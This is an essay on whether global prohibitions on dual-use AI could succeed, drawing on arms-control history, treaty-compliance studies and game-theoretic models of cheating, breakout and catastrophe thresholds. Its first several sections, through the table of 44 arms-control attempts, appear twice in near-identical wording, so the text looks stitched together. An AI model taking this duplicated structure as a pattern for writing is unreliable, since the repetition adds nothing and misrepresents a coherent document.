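# Can global prohibitions on dual-use AI technology work? What past bans and game theory show

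## What counts as a global ban, and what counts as success

A global ban is a rule among states that forbids making, holding or using something altogether. States have agreed on such rules for chemical and biological weapons, for lasers designed to blind soldiers and for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Researchers and campaigners now propose bans on certain kinds of artificial intelligence (AI), from weapons that pick their own targets to systems that would outdo people at nearly all intellectual work. The comparison with past bans is awkward because AI is a dual-use technology, meaning that it has valuable peaceful uses as well as dangerous or military ones. A state that gives up blinding lasers loses little else, whereas much of what makes an AI system dangerous also makes it useful.

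### Rules that forbid and rules that only limit

People use the word "ban" for several kinds of rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a full ban, since it forbids developing, producing, stockpiling and using the weapons. Many other agreements forbid much less. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) sorts arms control agreements by the stage of a weapon's life they apply to.

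A quantity limit caps how much of something each party may have without requiring anyone to give it up. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, restricted the size of navies. A non-proliferation rule tries to limit ownership to those who already have the technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, forbids every other member to acquire the weapons, and offers all members access to nuclear power in return. A ban on use in war still allows production, as the Geneva Protocol of 1925 did for poison gas. Export controls restrict sales abroad. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, 42 countries agree to restrict exports of certain conventional weapons and dual-use technologies that they continue to make themselves. Scharre and Lamberth describe arrangements of this sort as "security cartels". Informal norms involve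 no written agreement. In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union both held back from deploying neutron bombs, nuclear weapons that kill mainly by radiation.

The differences affect what we can conclude from the evidence. If export controls have slowed the spread of missiles, we learn something about how rich states keep an advantage, but little about whether those states would give up their own missiles.

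### How treaties bind

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Signing usually shows that a government supports the text. Ratification, often after a vote in the national legislature, is the formal consent, and the obligations begin once the treaty enters into force. According to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, a state that never signed can sometimes join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. A joining state may also enter a reservation, a statement that it does not accept a particular provision, unless the treaty forbids this. Many treaties, including the NPT, let members leave. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that North Korea is the only state to have left the NPT. No world police force enforces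 treaties. When a state cheats, other states can impose sanctions, stop complying themselves, use force or do nothing. A treaty also doesn't normally bind companies directly, so each government has to pass and enforce its own law before the rule affects them.

### What an AI ban would apply to

Companies train most of the leading AI models. During training, a program adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model performs well on its training data and tasks. This requires many thousands of specialized processors (AI chips), housed together in data centers. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Large runs take more than 10^25 FLOP. The finished weights are a computer file. Some developers keep that file secret and sell access to the model.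 Others publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify and which nobody can recall.

A prohibition could target a use of AI, a capability, or the size of a training run. A ban on a use might forbid letting an AI system choose and attack human targets without a person's approval. This leaves the technology available to everyone, and a breach may become visible only when it happens. A ban on a capability forbids anyone to build a system that can do a certain thing. The most sweeping proposals of this kind concern superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive work. Such a ban addresses the danger directly, but a developer may have to build and test a system to learn whether it is prohibited. A ban on training above a set size applies whatever the developer intends to do with the model. Inspectors could check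 training size in advance, but the rule would forbid some harmless large models and miss some dangerous small ones.

### Four yardsticks

People who say a ban "worked" or "failed" often mean different things. At least four outcomes could count as success. Elimination means that nobody makes, holds or uses the banned thing any more. A large reduction means that much less of it exists than otherwise would. Delay means that it arrives or spreads later than it would have. Finally, a ban can prevent the worst use of something that still exists, perhaps in large quantities. In the Second World War, for example, the main powers held stocks of poison gas but largely did not use them in battle.

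The right comparison for each of these is with what would have happened without the ban. Conditions just before the ban are a poor substitute, because they also change for other reasons.

A ban can succeed by some measures and fail by others. Suppose that states ban a pesticide that terrorists could turn into a poison gas. Factories made 100,000 tons a year before the ban, and ten years later illegal workshops make 8,000. The ban has not eliminated the pesticide, but it seems to have cut production by 92 percent. However, a cheaper pesticide has since come on the market, and production would have dropped to 20,000 tons without the ban. The ban itself therefore cut production by 12,000 tons, or 60 percent. Chemists had expected a deadlier version within five years, but it took fifteen because nobody would fund work on an illegal product, so the ban also delayed that version by ten years. If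 a group then buys some of the illegal pesticide and releases the gas in a train station, the ban has still failed to prevent the kind of attack that most worried the states that adopted it.

The most important measure of success depends on how harm grows with quantity. The damage from ozone-depleting chemicals depends on the total released, so a remaining tenth does very roughly a tenth of the harm. If a single AI system could cause a catastrophe, one remaining producer may be enough, so a 92 percent reduction may offer little protection. Delay is harder to value because it is worth a lot if people use the time to develop safeguards and perhaps nothing if they don't.

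### The historical count

Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, and give a verdict on each. Grouped roughly, the verdicts come out like this:

| Verdict | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful, or generally so | 25 | Poisoned bullets (1675), weapons on the moon (1967), blinding lasers (1995) |
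| Partly successful | 4 | Incendiary weapons (1980), Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) |
| Short-lived, or collapsed later | 6 | Size of navies (1922–1936), intermediate-range missiles (1987) |
| Failed | 6 | Crossbows (1139), bombing of undefended cities (1907) |
| Unknown | 3 | Poisoned arrows and other weapons in ancient India |

Of the 41 attempts with a known outcome, 25 succeeded. That is about 61 percent, higher than cynics about arms control would usually expect, but I would not treat it as a success rate.

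## What counts as a global ban, and what counts as success

A global prohibition, or ban, is a rule among states that forbids making, holding or using something altogether. States have agreed on such rules for chemical and biological weapons, for lasers designed to blind soldiers and for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Researchers and campaigners now propose bans on some kinds of artificial intelligence (AI), from weapons that pick their own targets to systems that would outdo people at nearly all intellectual work. AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it has valuable peaceful uses as well as dangerous or military ones. The comparison with past bans is awkward because much of what makes an AI system dangerous also makes it useful, whereas a state that gives up blinding lasers gives up little else.

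### Rules that forbid and rules that only limit

People use the word "ban" for several kinds of rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a full ban because it forbids developing, producing, stockpiling and using the weapons. Many other agreements forbid much less. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) sorts them by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply.

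A quantity limit caps how much of something each party may have without banning it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, restricted the size of navies. A non-proliferation rule tries to keep a weapon from spreading to new countries. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, forbids every other member to acquire the weapons, and offers all of them access to nuclear power in return. A ban on use in war still allows production, as the Geneva Protocol of 1925 did for poison gas. Export controls restrict sales abroad. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, 42 countries agree to restrict exports of certain conventional weapons and dual-use technologies that they remain free to make themselves. Scharre and Lamberth call such arrangements "security cartels". Informal norms are unwritten. In the 1970s the United States and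 the Soviet Union both refrained from deploying neutron bombs, nuclear weapons that kill mainly by radiation, without any explicit agreement.

These differences affect how to interpret the evidence. If export controls have slowed the spread of missiles, that is evidence of how heavily armed states keep an advantage, but weak evidence of whether they would give up their own missiles.

### How treaties bind

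A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. A government usually signs a treaty to show that it supports the text. It formally consents by ratifying the treaty, often after a vote in the national legislature, and its obligations begin once the treaty enters into force. A state that never signed can sometimes join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. Unless the treaty forbids it, a joining state may also enter a reservation, which is a statement that it does not accept a particular provision. Many treaties let members leave, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though North Korea is the only state to have left it, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*

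No world police force enforces global bans. When a state cheats, other states can impose sanctions, stop complying themselves, use force or do nothing. Treaties also don't normally bind companies directly, so each government has to pass and enforce its own law before a ban has any effect in a factory or laboratory.

### What an AI ban would apply to

Companies train most of the leading AI models. In training, a program adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model performs well on its training data and tasks. Training uses many thousands of specialized processors (AI chips) housed together in data centers. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Large runs take more than 10^25 FLOP. The finished weights are a computer file. Some developers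 keep that file secret and sell access to the model. Others publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify and nobody can withdraw.

A ban could prohibit a particular use of AI, such as letting a system choose and attack human targets without a person's approval. It could also prohibit building any system with a certain capability. The broadest proposals of this kind concern superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive work. A third option is to prohibit training runs above a set size, whatever the developer plans to do with the model.

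A ban can target use, capability or training size, and each target has a weakness. A ban on use leaves the technology in everyone's hands, and a breach may become visible only when it happens. A ban on capability addresses the danger directly, but a developer may have to build and test a system to learn whether it is banned. Inspectors could in principle check training size in advance, but a limit on it would forbid some harmless large models and miss some dangerous small ones.

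### Four yardsticks

People often mean different things when they say a ban "worked" or "failed", and at least four outcomes could count as success. Elimination means nobody makes, holds or uses the banned thing any more. A large reduction means much less of it exists than would have without the ban. Delay means it arrives or spreads later than it would have. Finally, a ban can prevent the worst use of something that still exists, perhaps in large quantities. In the Second World War, the main powers held stocks of poison gas but largely refrained from using them on the battlefield.

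The right comparison for each of these is with what would have happened without the ban. Conditions just before the ban are a poor substitute, because they can change for other reasons too.

A ban can succeed by some measures and fail by others, as an invented example shows. Suppose that states ban a pesticide which terrorists could turn into a poison gas. Factories made 100,000 tons a year before the ban, and ten years later illegal workshops make 8,000, so the ban has not eliminated the pesticide. Production has fallen by 92 percent, but part of that fall would have happened anyway because a cheaper pesticide came on the market. Without the ban, production would have dropped to 20,000 tons, so the ban reduced it by a further 12,000 tons, or 60 percent. The ban also delays a deadlier version by ten years. Chemists had expected it within five years, but it takes fifteen because nobody will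 fund work on an illegal product. Then a group buys some of the illegal output and releases the gas in a train station, so the ban fails by the measure that mattered most to the states that imposed it.

The most important measure of success depends on how harm grows with the quantity of the banned item. Damage from ozone-depleting chemicals depends on the total released, so a remaining tenth does very roughly a tenth of the harm. If a single AI system could cause a catastrophe, one producer may be enough, so a 92 percent reduction is not very reassuring. Delay is harder to value because it is worth a lot if people use the time to develop safeguards, but perhaps nothing otherwise.

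### The historical count

Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, and give a verdict on each. Grouped roughly, the verdicts come out like this:

| Verdict | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful, or generally so | 25 | Poisoned bullets (1675), weapons on the moon (1967), blinding lasers (1995) |
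| Partly successful | 4 | Incendiary weapons (1980), Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) |
| Short-lived, or collapsed later | 6 | Size of navies (1922–1936), intermediate-range missiles (1987) |
| Failed | 6 | Crossbows (1139), bombing of undefended cities (1907) |
| Unknown | 3 | Poisoned arrows and other weapons in ancient India |

Of the 41 attempts with a known outcome, 25 succeeded, or about 61 percent, which is better than cynics about arms control would expect. But this rate is not a reliable estimate of the next treaty's chances. The two authors judged the outcomes themselves, and they counted an attempt as a success if states showed restraint in developing, producing, deploying or using the weapon, which combines several different standards. The attempts are also very unequal, since keeping weapons off the moon and the whole of the NPT each count as one.

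Few of the 44 are full prohibitions, either. Only eight are rules or norms that took effect against making or possessing the weapon at all, and one of those is domestic, the near-ban on firearms in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. Seven of the eight count as successes. The other, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, held through the Cold War and then collapsed. This success rate overstates how well attempts at prohibition work, because it leaves out bans that states rejected, such as the attempt to ban submarines, which they never ratified.

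### The selection problem

States choose which treaties to write, and they are likely to prefer ones they will find easy to keep. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, examined how this affects the evidence on compliance. They were responding to scholars who had found that states mostly comply with their treaties, with hardly any enforcement, and who concluded that breaches come from vague texts, weak administrations and social or economic upheaval far more than from deliberate cheating.

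Downs and colleagues reply with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do harm. She goes to concerts in two districts and hears as few wrong notes from the orchestras that have lost 75 percent of their rehearsals as from the others. She decides that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

Downs and colleagues propose measuring a treaty's difficulty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Scharre and Lamberth count the nuclear arms limits between Washington and Moscow, from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2011, as one success. But Downs and colleagues observe that SALT I froze land-based missile launchers at the number the two sides already had or were building, and that SALT II left room for total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The later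 START agreement cut warheads by about 40 percent, but it coincided with the end of the Soviet system, and nobody can say with much confidence what Moscow would have done otherwise. The two verdicts are compatible because the parties kept to the limits, even though the early ones required little change.

In theory, we should expect this pattern because the deeper the cut, the more a party gains by cheating while the others comply, and the harsher the punishment needed to deter it. In a worked example, Downs and colleagues take two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 percent. If each side threatens to suspend cooperation for two periods after a breach, that is enough to sustain a treaty that lowers tariffs by 5 percent. Even a threat to suspend cooperation forever will not sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. States that cannot arrange strong punishments will therefore tend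 to sign shallow treaties and keep them, which will make their compliance record look excellent.

States tend to ban what they want least. Scharre and Lamberth consider a weapon's military value the most important factor in whether states want to restrain it at all, and they agree that most successful bans have covered weapons that were not particularly effective. The success of those bans is poor evidence that a ban would work on a technology that governments and companies want badly.

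Selection may explain part of the record. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) distinguishes two possibilities: a treaty may constrain its members by changing what they do, or it may only screen for states that would have behaved that way anyway. A reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), accepts that selection bias is a real problem but argues that a treaty can do both, so evidence of screening does not disprove constraint. That seems right, and it means that anyone assessing a treaty's success has to estimate its constraining effect case by case.

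The NPT is the ban whose effect researchers have tried hardest to measure. In the 1960s many people expected 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within a few decades, and today there are nine. Those forecasts may have been wrong, however, and CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains why better comparisons are hard to find. Some countries joined gladly because they never wanted the bomb. Others wanted it but joined under pressure, and in others a later government may have regretted joining. These countries look alike from outside because a government with nuclear ambitions has good reason to hide them. Of 13 statistical studies, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

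In the strongest of these attempts, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) first estimated how likely each country was to ratify in a given year, then compared members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. Non-members had an estimated 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and members 1.14 percent. At those rates, the chance over a decade would be roughly 50 percent for non-members and 11 percent for members. Hidden motives could account for part of the gap, though CSIS notes that they would have to be very influential to reverse the result. This is decent evidence that a rule restrained some states from seeking a weapon they might have wanted. However, it concerns only the spread of nuclear weapons, and the five recognized nuclear powers kept theirs.

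### What happens across many treaties

A 2022 review by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* was the first to gather the quantitative studies of treaties in every field. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 evaluations, as Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. In *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier told Nautilus that about 82 of these evaluations, covering 53 treaties, reported enough detail to pool. The researchers converted the results to a common statistical scale and combined them by policy area.

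*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security, the pooled effect was not distinguishable from zero. Outside trade and finance, the only design choice associated with better results was enforcement, meaning the prospect of a specific penalty such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency requirements made no measurable difference. Smaller negotiating groups seemed to do better than large ones. Effects were largest around signature, much smaller around ratification and absent at entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman take this as a sign that the attention and social pressure of the negotiations do more than the legal obligation.

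These results apply only loosely to prohibitions, though they are sobering for anyone drafting a global AI treaty. The review groups treaties by subject, so bans share a category with rules that only limit or coordinate. A pooled effect near zero can hide treaties that worked, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some have had too little rigorous study to show a benefit. The enforcement finding fits Downs and colleagues' argument, but it has its own selection problem, because governments that accept penalties may be the ones that already meant to comply. The null result on transparency is weak evidence about inspections, because publishing a report on children's rights is very different from letting inspectors count missiles.

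### Technologies that nobody built

All of these studies start from a treaty. *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas in Verfassungsblog, starts from the technologies instead and collects candidate cases of inventions that states or firms delayed, dropped or never built. By his count, governments undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on "death dust", a radiological weapon. The physicist Edward Teller's proposed 10-gigaton bomb, with about 670,000 times the yield of the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built.

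Maas thinks that such cases are undercounted, because an unbuilt machine leaves little trace and people assume afterwards that it could never have worked. He may well be right, but the reasons for restraint varied. Treaties ended the weather-modification programs of the Vietnam era, and concern about risks and treaty commitments kept the United States from pursuing several exotic nuclear and missile-defense projects. Nuclear-powered aircraft were abandoned because of cost as well as risk, and French hovertrains because of conflicts of interest among officials. These cases are good evidence that states don't always build whatever would give them an advantage. They also make it harder to credit a ban with success, since some of what a ban forbids would have gone unbuilt anyway.

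Maas is cautious about applying this to AI. Restraint was easier in the past when a technology took a long time to develop, with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. He finds these features weak or missing in AI. A nuclear-powered bomber would have earned its builders nothing until it could fly, whereas AI developers can sell each model while they work on the next.

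## When keeping a ban is each party's best choice

No world police force can compel states to keep a ban, so a lasting ban has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it, given what the others do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when an agreement is self-enforcing.

Game theory's central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. If everyone drives on the left, for example, a driver who switches to the right will crash, so nobody switches. Driving on the right is also an equilibrium, for the same reason. An equilibrium is stable, but it can be bad for everyone in it, as when two states are stuck in an arms race that both would prefer to end.

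### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Suppose two rival states, A and B, have agreed to ban a weapon. Each can comply or cheat by secretly building it. The table lists both states' scores for each outcome, with A's first.

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B complies, A gets 5 points by cheating and 3 by complying. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by complying. A therefore does better by cheating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both cheat and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had complied. Games with this structure are called prisoner's dilemmas.

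Trusting B to comply would give A more reason to cheat, because A gains 2 points by cheating on a compliant B and only 1 by cheating against a cheating B. A reliable penalty of 2.5 points for cheating would make compliance A's better choice whatever B does. If B complied, A would get 2.5 by cheating and 3 by complying. If B cheated, A would get −1.5 by cheating and 0 by complying. However, someone has to impose the penalty.

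Now change one number. Suppose the weapon is so dangerous to its owner that having it alone is worth only 2 points.

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A cheats** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by complying if B complies, but still does best by cheating if B cheats. The game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both comply and one in which both cheat. This is a trust game, in which each party prefers to keep the agreement if, and only if, it expects the other to keep it. It is also called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a rabbit.

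In a trust game, A should comply if it thinks B is more likely to comply than to cheat. If A thinks there is a probability p that B will comply, complying is worth 3p points on average and cheating is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so complying is worth more when p is above one half. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspections matter only if they lead to penalties for cheating, but in a trust game it may be enough for them to show each side that the other is complying. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that competition to build superintelligence is a trust game, so verification of a ban would not need to be perfect.

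### Why assurance can fail

Two states can both want a ban and still fail to keep one. Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that the main obstacle is fear of being exploited, which here means complying while the other side cheats. That outcome scores 0 in the table above. If it scored −10 and the other scores stayed the same, A would need to be about 92 percent confident that B would comply before complying made sense. At −100, A would need to be about 99 percent confident. In both cases, the two states would still prefer mutual compliance to any other outcome.

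Jervis observes that states that can survive being cheated don't have to act on the first ambiguous sign of danger. They can wait to see what the other side does before responding. For vulnerable states, waiting is too dangerous. American officials disagreed about how vulnerable the United States was when they debated a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of the program thought the country had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain."

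Another reason for doubt is that a government that sincerely supports a ban cannot bind its successors. Officials may also fail to notice that mutual restraint is possible. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memo about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo ranked the outcomes if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the possibility that neither would.

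### What repetition adds

States usually deal with each other year after year, so a state that cheats today can lose the benefits of cooperation later. The prospect of that loss can make compliance the best choice even in a prisoner's dilemma.

T is the score for cheating alone, R the score for mutual compliance and P the score for mutual cheating. In the first table, T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. The discount factor, d, measures how much a state values next year compared with this year. If d = 0.9, a point next year is worth 0.9 points now, and a point every year forever is worth 1/(1 − d), or 10 points. The chance each year that the other side catches a cheat is q. Once it does, both sides cheat forever and get P every year.

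Complying forever is worth R/(1 − d), or 30 points. A state that cheats for one year gets T immediately. With probability q, the other side catches it and it gets P every year from then on. With probability 1 − q, it escapes and goes back to getting R. Cheating is therefore worth

T + d[qP + (1 − q)R]/(1 − d).

Compliance is at least as good when R/(1 − d) is no smaller than this. Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and rearranging gives

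dq/(1 − d) ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

The right-hand side is the extra points from a year of cheating divided by the points a caught cheat loses each year afterwards, which here is 2/2, or 1. With d = 0.9, the left-hand side is 9q, so compliance holds if q, the chance of detection each year, is at least 1/9, or about 11 percent. The same condition applies to a state that plans to keep cheating until it is caught.

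The required chance of detection changes a lot with patience and temptation:

| Discount factor d | Cheating alone scores 5 | Scores 9 | Scores 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | impossible | impossible |
| 0.75 | 33% | 100% | impossible |
| 0.9 | 11% | 33% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 3% | 9% |

"Impossible" means that a party would do better by breaking the ban even if it were certain to be caught. A government that expects to lose power soon and cares little about what happens afterwards might be in the top row. The columns for larger temptations illustrate Downs and colleagues' point that deep agreements need strong punishments.

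Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, gives a computer-checked proof of the same condition. He also shows that where this simple threat fails, no more elaborate scheme of public rewards and punishments can sustain permanent full compliance, provided mutual cheating is the worst the others can inflict. But the proof assumes no false alarms and no sanctions from outside the game. If inspectors had a 5 percent chance each year of wrongly reporting a breach, a ban that ended at the first report would probably collapse within 14 years even if everyone complied. Dasdan notes that nobody has measured d or q for AI, so the 11 percent figure illustrates the logic and shouldn't guide the design of an inspection system.

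A long time horizon makes a treaty easier to enforce, but it can also delay signing. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that states have more reason to hold out for good terms when they expect an agreement to last.

Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023) note in *Why Does the Folk Theorem Do Not Seem to Work* that standard theory predicts more cooperation among states that meet repeatedly, yet history shows cycles of peace, arms races and war, and long-lasting disarmed peace is rare. Repetition makes cooperation possible but not likely, because permanent mutual cheating is also an equilibrium.

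### Threats that states would carry out

The calculation above relies on a threat to abandon the ban forever. Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, doubts that states would carry it out. After one breach, both sides would be better off forgiving it and starting again, and their diplomats can agree to do so. A state that foresees this has little reason to fear the threat.

Two countries can solve the problem with a milder punishment that fits the breach. The country that cheated has to comply for a while as the other breaks the rule, and then both comply again. The victim gains from this, so it has no reason to call off the punishment.

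When more countries join a ban, punishing one that leaves hurts more of the others. In one of Barrett's examples, each country that restrains itself loses 4 points and gives every country, itself included, 3 points. If five countries do this, each gets 15 − 4 = 11 points. If one of them leaves, it gets 12, because it still receives 3 points from each of the other four and no longer loses 4. The other four could retaliate by dropping the agreement, but then each would get 0 instead of the 8 it gets by carrying on. They will probably carry on, so a country does better by leaving.

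The same reasoning applies with four members and with three, but not with two. If one of the two leaves, the other would get −1 by keeping the ban alone, so it will drop the ban too, and the one that left will get nothing instead of 2 points. The treaty ends up with two members that get 2 points each and three outsiders that get 6 each, although each of the five could have had 11 if all had kept the ban.

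A treaty can keep many more members if each gains very little from it. If restraint takes 149 points from the country practicing it and gives every country 1 point, an agreement among 150 countries holds, because the others lose nothing by abandoning restraint if one member leaves. But each country's net gain is only 1 point. Barrett concludes that nearly universal treaties of this kind sustain full cooperation only when the total gains are small.

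This result applies to joining a treaty as much as to keeping one. In part of the analysis, Barrett assumes that states keep every treaty they sign, and the problem remains because a state can choose not to sign. A high compliance rate among members is therefore weak evidence that a ban is working if the states that matter most have not joined.

The model simplifies by assuming that all countries are identical and that outsiders enjoy the full benefit of other countries' restraint. In practice, members can make staying out less attractive by penalizing outsiders, as members of the ozone treaty did with trade restrictions. The difficulty of keeping a ban also depends on how many countries need to take part. If only two or three states could build the most advanced AI systems, a ban on those systems would avoid much of this difficulty, at least until more states caught up.

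### When one win is final

Repeated interaction deters cheating because a cheater stands to lose the future benefits of cooperation and its victim can still retaliate. A breakout, meaning a rapid push to acquire the banned capability, could remove both deterrents if it gave a state permanent military dominance, because its rivals could not punish it afterwards.

With the same scores and d = 0.9, mutual compliance forever is worth 30 points and mutual racing forever is worth 10. Suppose that a successful breakout gives the winner 5 points a year forever, or 50 in total, while discovery in time leads to mutual racing forever. If we ignore the time the attempt takes, cheating is worth less than compliance only when the chance of discovery in time is more than 50 percent. If a successful breakout is worth 100 points, that chance must be more than about 78 percent.

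These chances can't be compared directly with the 11 percent in the repeated game, where a party that cheats undetected this year can still be caught and lose everything next year. In a race for a final victory, catching the cheater too late makes no difference. If the breakout takes three years and inspectors have an 11 percent chance of finding it each year, their chance of finding it in time is only about 30 percent.

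A ban can deter cheating even when cheating would probably succeed. In a worked example in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a 32 percent chance of detection within the response window, the time in which rivals can still act, is enough to make a secret breakout no better than compliance. But a state that tried anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. In a trust game, a government's worry that a rival is irrational or desperate could then be enough to make that government race.

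A state has less reason to cheat on a ban if the resulting race could be dangerous and it might not win. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes a calculation in which racing carries at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and the prize for winning is modest. Under those assumptions, a state would need odds of about 3 to 1 in favor of winning before cheating made sense, but a somewhat larger prize would make cheating very tempting.

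There may also be a limit to how far rivals can safely disarm. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) models two states that choose each period how much to arm and whether to attack. They can restrain their military competition, but only up to a "war constraint". If low levels of arms make a surprise attack attractive, a cap on arms may last where a complete ban would not. This is a problem for proposals to prohibit a decisive technology, because the fewer such systems exist, the greater the advantage a single secret one might give.

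### A catastrophe that punishes everyone

So far, other states have had to impose every penalty for breaking an agreement. But if a violation pushed the world over a dangerous threshold, the violator would suffer the resulting disaster along with everyone else, and no government would have to decide whether to retaliate.

*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) shows how keeping a climate agreement can be each country's best choice. In the usual model, cutting emissions is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country bears the full cost of its own cuts and gets only a small share of the benefit. Barrett added a threshold at which damage suddenly jumps. If countries know where the threshold is and the loss is large enough, avoiding it is a Nash equilibrium. When everyone else has done their share, a country that falls short brings disaster on itself, so the threat of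 catastrophe enforces the agreement.

Doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because no country can prevent the disaster alone. The countries face a coordination problem much like a trust game, and a treaty can solve it by specifying what each country must do. Barrett illustrates this with an earlier laboratory game by Milinski and colleagues, in which six players received €40 each and had to contribute €120 between them or face a 90 percent chance of losing what they had left. Only half of the ten groups succeeded, mainly, Barrett argues, because the players were not allowed to communicate.

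A treaty asking for €20 from each of six players would be self-enforcing. If one dropped out, the other five could cut their contributions to €16.80 each, or €84 in total. The dropout would then have to contribute the missing €36 or expect to lose nearly everything. Either way, it would expect to end up with €4, compared with the €20 it would have kept by staying in.

Uncertainty about where the threshold lies usually prevents this. Each contribution then only makes disaster a little less likely, so each country weighs the full cost of contributing against its own share of a small reduction in risk, which brings back the prisoner's dilemma. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be matters much less in Barrett's model, because countries still know exactly what they must do to avoid it.

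### Testing the dividing line

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction on 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 10 poker chips costing €0.10 each and up to 10 costing €1 each. Every contributed chip paid each group member €0.05. If the group's total fell below a threshold, every member lost €15.

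Before contributing, each player proposed a group target and announced a personal pledge, but neither was binding. The players then contributed once, without a chance to respond to what the others did. In one version of the game, they knew the threshold was 150 chips. In four others, they knew only that it lay in a range centered on 150, with every value equally likely, and a computerized spinning wheel picked the value at the end.

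The theory predicts that a selfish player will buy another expensive chip only if this range is narrow enough. The chip costs its owner €1 and returns €0.05, so the net cost is €0.95. If the range is 10 chips wide, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by a tenth. That is worth €1.50 to a player who stands to lose €15, so the player buys it. If the range is 20 chips wide, the reduced risk is worth only €0.75, so the player keeps the money. The benefit equals the net cost at a width of 15/0.95, or 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg write this width as X/(cB − b), where X is the loss from catastrophe, cB the cost of an expensive chip and b its direct return to each player.

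Contributing was still much better for the group. With a range 20 chips wide, each additional expensive chip reduced the ten players' combined expected losses by €7.50. The players failed because each weighed only their own tenth of that benefit.

The results fit the prediction closely:

| Threshold | Groups that surely avoided catastrophe | Average group total | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
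|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 153.5 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 117.4 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 112.9 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 | 18% |

In the 145-to-155 game, the six groups that did not make themselves completely safe still had at least a 30 percent chance of escape. In the 140-to-160 game, no group had any chance, as the highest group contribution was 139 chips, one short of the bottom of the range. The difference between games on opposite sides of the dividing line was highly significant, but the differences among games on the same side were not.

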